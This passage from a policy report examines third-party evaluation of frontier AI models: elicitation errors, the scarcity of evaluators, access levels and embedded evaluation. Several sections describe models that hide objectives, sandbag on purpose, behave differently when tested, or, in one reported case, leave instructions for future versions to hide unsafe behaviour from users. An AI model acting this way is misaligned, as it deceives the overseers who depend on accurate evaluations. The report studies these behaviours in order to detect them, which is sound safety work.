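The assumption that inexperienced teams most easily overlook is that attempts are independent. If the same broken tool ruined all ten attempts, they provide little more evidence than one. Teams can also mistake noise for ability. In METR's experiment on training speed, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to have made progress until careful checking showed that their gains were random.

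### From a score to a judgement about risk

The last step is to decide what the score means outside the test. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. AISI had switched off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, used no cloud services and had no real users. The Code's glossary lists documenting such differences as one way to demonstrate external validity.

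Zero Energy had no defenders, which made the attack easier, but it also had none of the old, forgotten equipment that real networks often contain and attackers can exploit. AISI also thought that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human helper could improve the results. No formula combines all of this into a probability of harm, so somebody who knows real networks has to judge the risk.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, according to Help Net Security. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That conclusion relies as much on knowledge of the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters as on the test. An evaluator without that knowledge would probably have repeated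 the score or guessed at what it meant for real networks.

Tests can also exaggerate what a model will do in practice. METR is best known for its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic because they suit automatic scoring, involve no other agents and are set up so that mistakes rarely have consequences. METR has acknowledged these differences from real work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

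Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test-based horizons are badly misleading about real work. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, as do the methods of estimating how long people need. Agents at OpenAI also did much better at some types of work than others, completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Still, an evaluator would be wrong to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to replace a researcher for three days. The gap between tests and real work may matter less for a risk such as cyberattacks, because an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model.

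### Why mistakes tend to hide danger

Some of these errors make a model look too capable, as the router did in Zero Energy, but the more common ones make it look too weak. A poor prompt, a short time limit, a broken tool, an active safety filter or a model that holds back will all lower the score. One real instance of dangerous behavior shows that a model is capable of it, whereas a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator didn't manage to elicit it. Less skilled teams are therefore especially prone to false negatives, meaning evaluations that report no danger where there is one.

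False alarms are also more likely to be discovered than missed dangers. A lab has good reason to contest a finding that its model is dangerous, and people recheck the transcripts when a model unexpectedly succeeds at a task. A reassuring result suits the lab and lets the evaluator finish on time, so nobody has as much reason to question it.

The order in which evaluators work can make this worse. AISI's early approach was to start with quick automated tests and move on to expert testing and studies with human participants if the first results were worrying. This is a sensible use of scarce specialists, but if the quick tests miss a dangerous ability, the specialists never look at it. AISI listed false negatives in the early tests as an open problem.

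Suppose the lab whose own team measured 52% for laboratory troubleshooting had found outside evaluators after all, and they got 35%. The lower score would probably mean that the outsiders knew the model less well and elicited less of its ability. The lab should therefore base its decision on the 52% unless someone finds an error in it, rather than average the two scores or take the lower one as good news.

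### Why the skill dates quickly

The tasks behind METR's original time horizon mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). That was enough when the best models could handle tasks of about an hour. But the horizon doubled roughly every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and at that rate it grows from one hour to eight in a year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that by April 2026, METR's estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours because sufficiently hard tasks were running out. An evaluator can hardly base a safety decision on a range that wide.

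METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, but these are expensive. To measure how hard a task is, METR has people do it first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of doing this for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. With two people per task, that is 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of testing any models.

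Details of method also start to matter more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that different assumptions barely changed the speed of progress but did change the time horizons themselves. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These differences matter less to a regulator interested in the trend than to a lab that has to add safeguards once its model passes a fixed level.

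AISI also underestimated how quickly models would improve. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then built Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two had solved it by the start of December. If the specialists who build these tests can misjudge the next eight months, a team that last evaluated a model two years ago will probably choose tasks that are too easy, time limits that are too short, or both. Schemes that certify evaluators for several years at a time therefore risk relying on teams whose knowledge is out of date.

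AI may ease part of the shortage, since it can already help review transcripts and mark answers. It is much less useful for deciding what to test. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

### What outsiders know that labs do not

Evaluators need subject expertise to judge the answers they elicit, and labs may lack it even though they know their models best and employ many of the people who are good at elicitation. A lab's engineers may know how to get the longest and most detailed answer about growing a virus but be unable to tell whether the method would work, as an experienced virologist could. In nuclear security, the information needed to judge an answer may be secret, and available to a government specialist but not to the lab's staff. AISI similarly pointed out that state evaluators can draw on national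 security information.

Safety engineering is another example. People who have worked on aircraft or nuclear power stations are used to asking how several minor faults could combine into an accident, and what evidence would justify calling a system safe. Software companies have less experience of this. Zero Energy depended on outside knowledge from SpecterOps and the NCSC, although AISI had one of the largest evaluation teams in the world.

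Subject specialists are strongest on the threat model, task design and the final judgement about risk, but they may not be good at elicitation. A virologist who gets a poor answer cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or needed a different prompt. The Code's requirement for both kinds of expertise therefore makes sense. A small evaluator with excellent biologists could borrow the lab's engineers for the elicitation, and would probably get a more accurate score. But it would then depend on the company it is checking for the step where a lack of effort is hardest to notice.

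## How many qualified evaluators there are and why they are scarce

The EU has no official list of organisations that could evaluate a frontier model for systemic risks. California passed a law in September 2026 to create a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The figures available now cover broader groups, such as everyone who tests AI models or everyone who attended a workshop.

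### What the counts include

The most direct estimate comes from Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for laws on independent checks of AI companies. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), he put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. This seems to include everyone who evaluates AI models, whatever they test for. The labs themselves turn to only a handful of small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

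More than 70 organisations took part in the AI Office's first workshop, in December 2024, according to the Danish version of a later European Commission announcement, *EU's AI-kontor afholder workshop med fysisk fremmøde*. But the European AI Office's *Call for evaluators* (2024) was open to many kinds of research groups and included topics such as discrimination and privacy, so a group could be excellent at measuring whether a model leaks personal data and know nothing about viruses.

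For the second workshop, in April 2025, the AI Office asked applicants to submit an evaluation relevant to systemic risks, and independent reviewers assessed recent evaluations beforehand. For the third, in July 2026, it selected 20 organisations, of which 19 attended, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Applicants for the third workshop needed either experience of evaluating models or a record of influential policy papers, so some of the 20 may never have tested a model. But the AI Office chose those 20 only for an online discussion, so the drop from 70 to 20 doesn't show that the field shrank.

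Probably far fewer than a few dozen organisations could evaluate a new flagship model for one of the Code's four compulsory risks. Even a respected organisation in this field may not do evaluations. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, develops standards for AI audits but does not want to conduct any.

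The organisations are also small. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and about 35 by September 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Both figures cover all staff, not just those who test models. The UK's AISI is larger and reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025. But it is a government body that chooses its own work, so a lab cannot simply hire it.

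### Why there are so few

METR's job adverts show how expensive good evaluators have become. In 2024, METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 a year. It later advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* at a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with much more for exceptional candidates. By September 2026 its highest advertised salary was $503,000. Yet METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers, and that the problem was talent rather than money. METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million, enough to pay that top salary for a year to 140 people, four times its current staff.

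Kahn notes that few people have the necessary mix of technical and governance knowledge, and that AI labs often lure them away with lucrative offers. Labs can also offer shares, which non-profits cannot. Public bodies are in an even weaker position. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that most governments struggle to build and keep this expertise, and that a body overseeing AI auditors would need to pay more than government salaries. Audit firms can pay well, but they may find it hard to justify to their senior accountants why an AI researcher earns far more.

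Some of the knowledge is also hard to get outside a lab. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which training choices tend to make a model cheat and what a failed run looks like. METR's 2024 advert listed experience at a frontier lab as a bonus, as well as experience making large-model training more efficient. Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the labs during their careers. People who are both qualified and independent are therefore even scarcer.

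Computing and test materials add to the cost. AISI's successful attacks on Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars each, but a good test can cost far more to build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about each flaw would cost EquiStamp $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. METR gets free computing credits from the major AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. A new evaluator without such credits has to fund its computing another way.

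In some fields, such as nuclear security, evaluators also need a security clearance. Governments usually reserve clearances for their own citizens, the checks can take months, and one country does not automatically accept another's clearance. Audit firms therefore cannot quickly fill a shortage by hiring foreign specialists.

Finally, demand for outside evaluations has been too uncertain for evaluation organizations to hire in advance. Labs have mostly used outside evaluators voluntarily, and a lab can cancel or postpone a project when its release plans change. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model.

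Demand for evaluators grew abruptly in 2026. In July, Illinois passed a law that requires third-party audits of whether AI companies keep their own promises. In September, six large American companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A bill in Massachusetts would go further and require independent evaluations of catastrophic risks roughly every four months (Irwin, 2026). In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills to staff such a system. The same people would also have to do the evaluations under the EU's Code.

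### Audit firms and specialist evaluators

Large audit, consulting and certification firms have the staff that specialist evaluators lack. Accenture, which Anthropic chose in September 2026 for an embedded evaluation, has several hundred thousand employees. These firms know how to follow a written procedure, keep records that another team can check, and work in many countries.

Brundage and colleagues point out that a lab might sue an auditor if the lab's share price fell after a critical report. A small evaluator might therefore decline to audit the most dangerous models, where an outside check matters most. A large firm could survive such a lawsuit, but it has more to lose and might word its findings more cautiously.

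But these firms' existing AI services are mostly unsuitable for assessing systemic risks. The British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three such services in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One tests finished applications, such as a company's customer service chatbot, for correct answers, factual consistency and offensive language, but does not measure dangerous abilities. The other two cover biometric systems and how a company manages a product's risks. Competitors such as DEKRA, SGS and the German TÜV companies offer similar services, including document reviews and preparation for conformity assessments.

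Specialist evaluators know how to elicit a model's abilities and interpret its behaviour, but they have few staff. When Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October 2026, the work took up about a sixth of METR's staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people are far too few to audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

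Much of the work Krell describes does not require an AI specialist. Audit firm staff can check whether a lab investigated every incident it recorded, while METR's researchers design the tests. Brundage has suggested "dream teams" that combine an audit firm, a cybersecurity testing firm, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps an academic. Brundage and colleagues warn in their paper that such teams are hard to coordinate and can blur who is responsible for the result.

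Mixed teams are promising for audits of whole companies but would help less with the Code's model evaluations, which audit firms are least able to staff.

### An estimate of demand

By a rough calculation, the Code's outside evaluations might require about 45 full-time people. This assumes that eight labs each release four models a year that need outside evaluation, and that each model needs a separate evaluation for each of the four compulsory risks, which makes 128 evaluations a year. If each evaluation takes four people four weeks, the total is 2,048 person-weeks, or about 45 people working 45 weeks a year.

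These inputs are only illustrative, but most have some evidence behind them. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed 5 to 15 providers. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, which supports the assumption of four weeks. The Massachusetts bill's four-month interval would mean three rounds of evaluation a year rather than four. The Code's exemption for similar models could reduce the number further.

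The least certain input is how much work one evaluation takes. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send a team of six for four months, according to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is about 104 person-weeks to examine one risk at one lab, which is whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

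| Assumptions (four risks in each case) | Evaluations a year | Person-weeks | Full-time people, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 labs, 4 rounds a year, 16 person-weeks each | 128 | 2,048 | 45 |
| The same, but 3 rounds a year | 96 | 1,536 | 34 |
| The same as the first row, but 5 labs | 80 | 1,280 | 28 |
| The same as the first row, but 15 labs | 240 | 3,840 | 85 |
| 8 labs, 3 rounds a year, 104 person-weeks each | 96 | 9,984 | 222 |

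Apollo's project goes well beyond what Appendix 3.5 requires, since it also covers training data, monitoring and the use of models inside the company. The last row therefore shows that a much deeper check of every lab would take more than six times METR's staff. The other estimates look manageable, and the first is only ten people more than METR employs.

### Why a small total can still mean a shortage

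Each risk needs its own specialists, and the work arrives unevenly through the year because labs release models when they are ready. The estimate of 45 people does not account for either of these constraints.

In the first example, the eight labs need 32 biology evaluations a year. At four weeks each, these keep an average of 32 × 4 / 52, or about 2.5, teams busy, so three biology teams might seem to be enough. But suppose that requests come at random times and that a lab cannot wait if every team is busy. Telephone engineers face the same problem when they decide how many lines an exchange needs, and they use Erlang's loss formula to solve it. With three teams and an average workload of *a* teams, the share of requests that find everyone busy is:

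(a³/6) / (1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6)

With *a* at about 2.46, this means 28% of the labs' requests would fail, even though there are enough biologists for an average month. To turn away fewer than 5%, the field would need six biology teams, or 24 people. The same calculation for all four risks gives 96 people, about twice the original estimate. If every evaluator could cover every risk, 15 teams, or 60 people, would be enough.

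The six biology teams would work less than half the time, and somebody would have to pay them for the rest. Evaluators that depend on individual contracts can't easily afford this, which is one reason to expect too few teams even if training were free. Labs could help by booking evaluators months ahead. Outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator. Rival labs also tend to release models close together, so peaks in demand may well be higher than they would be if releases were randomly timed.

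### Training more evaluators

Brundage and colleagues consider universities the most obvious source of new evaluators. Many graduate students and researchers already have the technical skills and would welcome the extra income. Brundage and colleagues propose giving them additional training, and would let people without formal accreditation do limited technical work on audits so they can learn on the job.

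This would probably work fastest for people who already have half of the expertise they need. A virologist with a PhD already meets one of the Code's indicators of expertise and mainly has to learn how to test models. Someone who starts working in evaluation in January 2027 and relies on the indicator of three years' relevant work would not meet it until 2030.

Experienced evaluators would also have to do much of the teaching, which would leave them less time for evaluations. METR's net growth of 15 people in two and a half years suggests that even a well-funded organisation grows slowly when it hires selectively. A training programme also cannot stop its best graduates from joining a lab.

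Two members of the US Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill that allows for this delay. Jacobs told Irwin that the government would do some of the checking until there were enough private organisations to do it. The EU could do the same only if the AI Office had evaluators to spare.

### Using AI to do part of the work

AI tools could help sooner. Evaluators already use them to mark answers and search transcripts, and AI agents can write much of the software for running a test. If such tools halved the time an evaluation takes, the original estimate would fall from 45 people to about 23. The number of teams needed at busy times would fall less. With two-week evaluations, the field would need four biology teams instead of six to turn away fewer than 5% of requests, and each team would still need someone who understands biology.

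Deciding what to test is harder to automate than running the tests, and METR had no success when it asked models to design new evaluations. Axios reports that one frontier lab dismissed Canal's concern about the price of software flaws because the lab's model could search the open internet for new ones by itself. Somebody would still have to confirm that the flaws were real and serious, and the model might cause damage by probing systems that people use. Evaluators can use AI to run many more tests, but for now they still need experienced people to choose the tests and interpret the results.

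## What evaluators are allowed to see and how long they get

An experienced evaluator who has four days and can only chat with a model may learn less about it than a new lab employee who can look up last month's test results. Suppose a virologist asks the model how to rescue a failed experiment and it refuses to answer. The virologist cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. The new employee may know nothing about viruses, but can ask an internal version of the model that has not been trained to refuse. More expertise would not solve this problem, because only the lab can provide that version.

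### What the Code requires labs to provide

Appendix 3.4 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lists what labs must give the teams that evaluate their models, and Appendix 3.5 extends the list to outside evaluators:

- Access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. "As appropriate", this extends to the model's written reasoning and to its internals, such as activations (the numbers it computes while it processes a text).
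- Information, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), relevant training data and past test results.
- Time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives the example that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Computing power, staff and engineering support, so that evaluators can repeat runs and fix bugs that lower the score.

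The lab must not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise, it could train its next model on the test questions.

Most of these duties depend on what "adequate" and "appropriate" mean. The Code requires labs to consider the security risks of deeper access, but does not specify which tests need access to a model's internals. If an evaluator thinks access through a chat window is not enough and the lab disagrees, the lab's view will normally prevail until the AI Office objects, which may be after the model is released.

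### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to make "appropriate" more concrete. It surveys public evaluation reports and the research literature, and sorts the kinds of access found there into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | Level 1 (black-box) | Level 2 (grey-box) | Level 3 (white-box) |
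|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Prompts, answers and written reasoning; versions from earlier in training; a version without trained refusals; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Reading and changing activations; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets; the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt; topics in the training data; the lab's statements about its own results; how well its safeguards work | How the lab ran its own tests; settings for tools and for generating answers | Full internal reports and transcripts; detailed contents of the training data |
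| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

Level 1 already offers much more than an ordinary chatbot subscription. The virologist could use the version without refusals and read the model's reasoning to see whether it contained the answer. The main weakness is that nobody can try every prompt. If a model misbehaves only when a particular phrase appears, an evaluator may have thousands of normal conversations with it and notice nothing.

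At level 2, evaluators can measure rare behaviour more efficiently. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 1 − 0.999^3,000 is about 0.95. An evaluator who can also see the probability of each token can calculate the answer's probability directly. If the answer has three tokens and the model gives each a 10% probability given the ones before it, the answer's probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. This works best for short answers, because a model can word a long set of instructions in many ways.

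Fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small set of examples, is probably the more important part of level 2. It can stop a model from refusing requests or bring out an ability that no prompt has revealed. Attackers can do the same if a lab publishes the model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it, so an evaluation without fine-tuning may underestimate what they can do with the model.

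At level 3, evaluators can examine how the model arrives at its answers. For example, they can train a probe, a small program that looks for activation patterns that tend to accompany lying. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried such methods on a closed frontier model. That is starting to change. According to thezvi, OpenAI agreed in November to let Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, analyse the internals of its models.

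The Code's glossary distinguishes best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to levels 1, 2 and 3, and treat level 1 as the minimum under the Code. This seems too lenient for a new flagship model, because Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation and lists fine-tuning, which level 1 does not allow, as one way to achieve it. Charnock and colleagues recommend level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, but the Code often exempts such models from outside evaluation. Most of the outside evaluations that the Code does require should therefore call for level 2 or higher.

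### What experiments show about access and skill

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether teams could find a flaw that the researchers had planted in a model. Labs often train a model using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers. The researchers taught their model about a list of invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then generally did whatever it believed would earn a high score, even when this made its answers worse. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective when people asked about it.

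*AuditBench* (2026) recounts how four teams had three days to investigate a model without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

This is only weak evidence that access matters more than skill, because just one team had restricted access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data also contained documents that described the invented flaws, so a team could find strong clues by searching it. If a model had picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data would probably not contain such documents.

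A later experiment came closer to the situation of an evaluator hired by a lab. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another tried to identify them. The second team was not allowed to compare the suspect models with each other or work out which original models they came from, because a real evaluator would usually have just one untrusted model. It could compare each suspect with a weaker model it knew to be harmless.

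Prompts alone were not enough to identify the underperforming models, which convincingly imitated weaker ones. Examining the models' internals was more promising but unreliable. Fine-tuning on correct answers worked best at restoring the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. A higher score therefore did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. This uncertainty hardly matters to an evaluator who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be.

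*AuditBench* compared investigative tools by having an AI agent use them on many models with different planted behaviours. The agent performed best with tools that only sent prompts to the model. White-box tools sometimes helped, but a tool that worked well on its own often added little once the agent had to decide when to use it and interpret its output.

These experiments therefore support access to training data and fine-tuning more strongly than access to activations. Fine-tuning is also easier for a lab to grant safely and takes less specialised skill to use. An evaluator with poor access should generally ask for training data and fine-tuning first, and ask for activations only if it has staff who can use them.

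### How long evaluators get

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model over five business days before release. According to NPR, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four business days, or six calendar days. The public knows this because SecureBio follows the AEF-1 standard, which calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio had a fifth of the 20 business days set out in that standard.

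Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Palisade Research estimates that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice, which gives them at most ten business days even if they start immediately and work until the release. Charnock and colleagues found no lab that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. The time labs allowed therefore fell short even of level 1, which was supposed to describe best practice.

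OpenAI may have met its commitments under the Code even though SecureBio had only four days. The 20 business days in Appendix 3.4 are an example, and OpenAI may have given other biology evaluators longer. But if OpenAI relied on SecureBio alone for this risk, it would have to explain to the AI Office why four days were adequate for a new flagship model.

With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs, according to Charnock and colleagues. They use what they already have, which tends to reveal only obvious problems. Long runs make this worse. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. At that length, an evaluator could complete three consecutive runs in six calendar days, or 15 in four weeks. It could start dozens of runs at once, but it would have to wait for one to finish before using the results to improve the next.

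Time also determines how useful the other kinds of access are. Evaluators can do little with a detailed breakdown of a lab's training data if their report is due four days later. Deeper access can save some time, since token probabilities replace many repeated samples, but evaluators still need days to build a test that does not yet exist.

A longer evaluation can also be less accurate, because the lab may keep changing the model during the 20 days and release a different version from the one evaluators tested. One reasonable solution is to let evaluators develop their tests on an early version and repeat the most important ones on the final version. Repeating those tests might take only a few days.

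### Why labs limit access

Some of the labs' security concerns are well founded. Evaluators who find ways around a model's safeguards hold information that criminals would want, and a dishonest evaluator could use the version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests to plan an attack. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. A skilled person with white-box access may be able to reconstruct some of the weights.

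Trade secrets are a related worry because evaluators often work for several competing labs, and a researcher who has seen how one lab filters its training data will still know it when visiting the next.

Charnock and colleagues argue that labs can manage most of these risks. A lab can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run their analyses through a restricted interface, or it can invite them to its offices. It can also use temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 "clearly within reach", which is convincing because labs have given outsiders most of level 2 access before, including fine-tuning and token probabilities. Level 3 is harder because some of the techniques that would let outsiders analyse a model without exposing its secrets are still too slow for the largest models.

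An evaluator probably gets only four days because of the release schedule, not security. Every extra week of testing delays a product while competitors launch theirs. Longer evaluations also take up more of the lab engineers' time, since they have to supervise access and answer questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms. An evaluator can refuse a four-day test, but the lab may then find someone less demanding or release the model without an outside evaluation.

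### Evaluators inside the lab

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies proposed embedded evaluation, which the European Commission defines as giving independent outsiders employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Outside evaluators usually test a nearly finished model, whereas embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and see how the lab uses it internally.

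Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final model is not enough. A model may cause harm inside the lab long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

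One of OpenAI's own findings illustrates the first and third problems. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who got access to the model a week before release might never have seen this, but one who could read its training records would have had a good chance of finding it.

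Apollo Research therefore wants third parties to assess whole training runs, including versions of the model from different stages, the tasks it practised on, the rewards it received and how the lab responded to warning signs. The rewards are particularly informative. If a model earned a high score for an answer that deceived the grader, evaluators have found a reason it might deceive people later, even if it has not yet done so in a test.

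Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising the work around safety claims that the lab makes and the evaluators try to verify or disprove. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four such claims about whether a model would secretly work against its developer:

- Training did not reward it for doing so.
- Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
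- It never attempted to do so while the lab was using it internally.
- If it reasoned about doing so, the lab would notice.

An outsider with only the finished model can properly test only the second claim. Testing the first requires training records, the third requires logs of internal use, and the fourth requires access to the lab's monitoring. The claims also make it easier to report clear results, because evaluators can say whether the evidence supports each one, contradicts it or is too thin to decide. However, evaluators may overlook a danger that the lab's claims don't cover.

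### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic became the first lab to announce such an arrangement on 18 September 2026, six days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

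The choice of Accenture was controversial because it already did business with Anthropic. According to Anthropic (2025), the two companies had agreed in December 2025 to form a joint business group to bring Claude models to large companies, and about 30,000 Accenture employees were to be trained on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude dangerous, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues sell. NPR reported that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, although it wants pooled or government funding in the long run.

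Faculty's staff may report everything they find, but a reader can't tell whether a mild conclusion reflects the evidence or the partnership. That makes a favourable report less useful to Anthropic as well. METR, whose researchers Anthropic let in a month later, is better placed because it sells nothing for the company.

### Conditions for embedding

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on how embedding should work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

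- Evaluators must be independent. Among other things, they should have no other significant commercial business with frontier labs.
- Each lab should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the lab's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions for reasons such as security and privacy. They should also be able to speak directly to the lab's board.
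- The lab must not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them or cutting off their funding.
- Their access should match that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Accenture does not appear to meet the first condition. It might still count as independent under the Code, because a consulting firm of its size hardly depends on one customer. The Code's definition is designed to exclude small evaluators that depend on a single lab for their income, and it may fail to exclude a large company with a product to sell.

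OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research and three other evaluators are better on independence and variety but worse on access. Apollo's researchers will be able to query versions of models from different stages of training and study code, data and rewards. But UA.News reports that their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that they may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

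Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Thezvi welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. That seems right, since an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without a list of approved names.

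Access to staff also helps evaluators little if the staff are afraid to talk. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators who arrive after such an episode may well get more cautious answers.

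### What the AI Office wants to know

The AI Office has not yet decided how embedded evaluation fits into the Act. On 27 November 2026, the European Commission invited experts to propose approaches for an online workshop in January 2027. It cited as examples the Forum's letter, Apollo's principles and a white paper by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Hungary has proposed that the EU place its own team inside the labs, but the workshop concerns independent evaluators.

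Many of the AI Office's questions concern points on which the first agreements differ. It asks whether evaluators should have access to a lab's training data, incident records and models used only internally, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how long evaluators should stay, how they could widen an investigation already under way, and who would settle a dispute over widening it. Finally, it asks on what grounds and for how long a lab may delay publication of a report, and whether the report should include a statement on whether missing material affects its conclusions.

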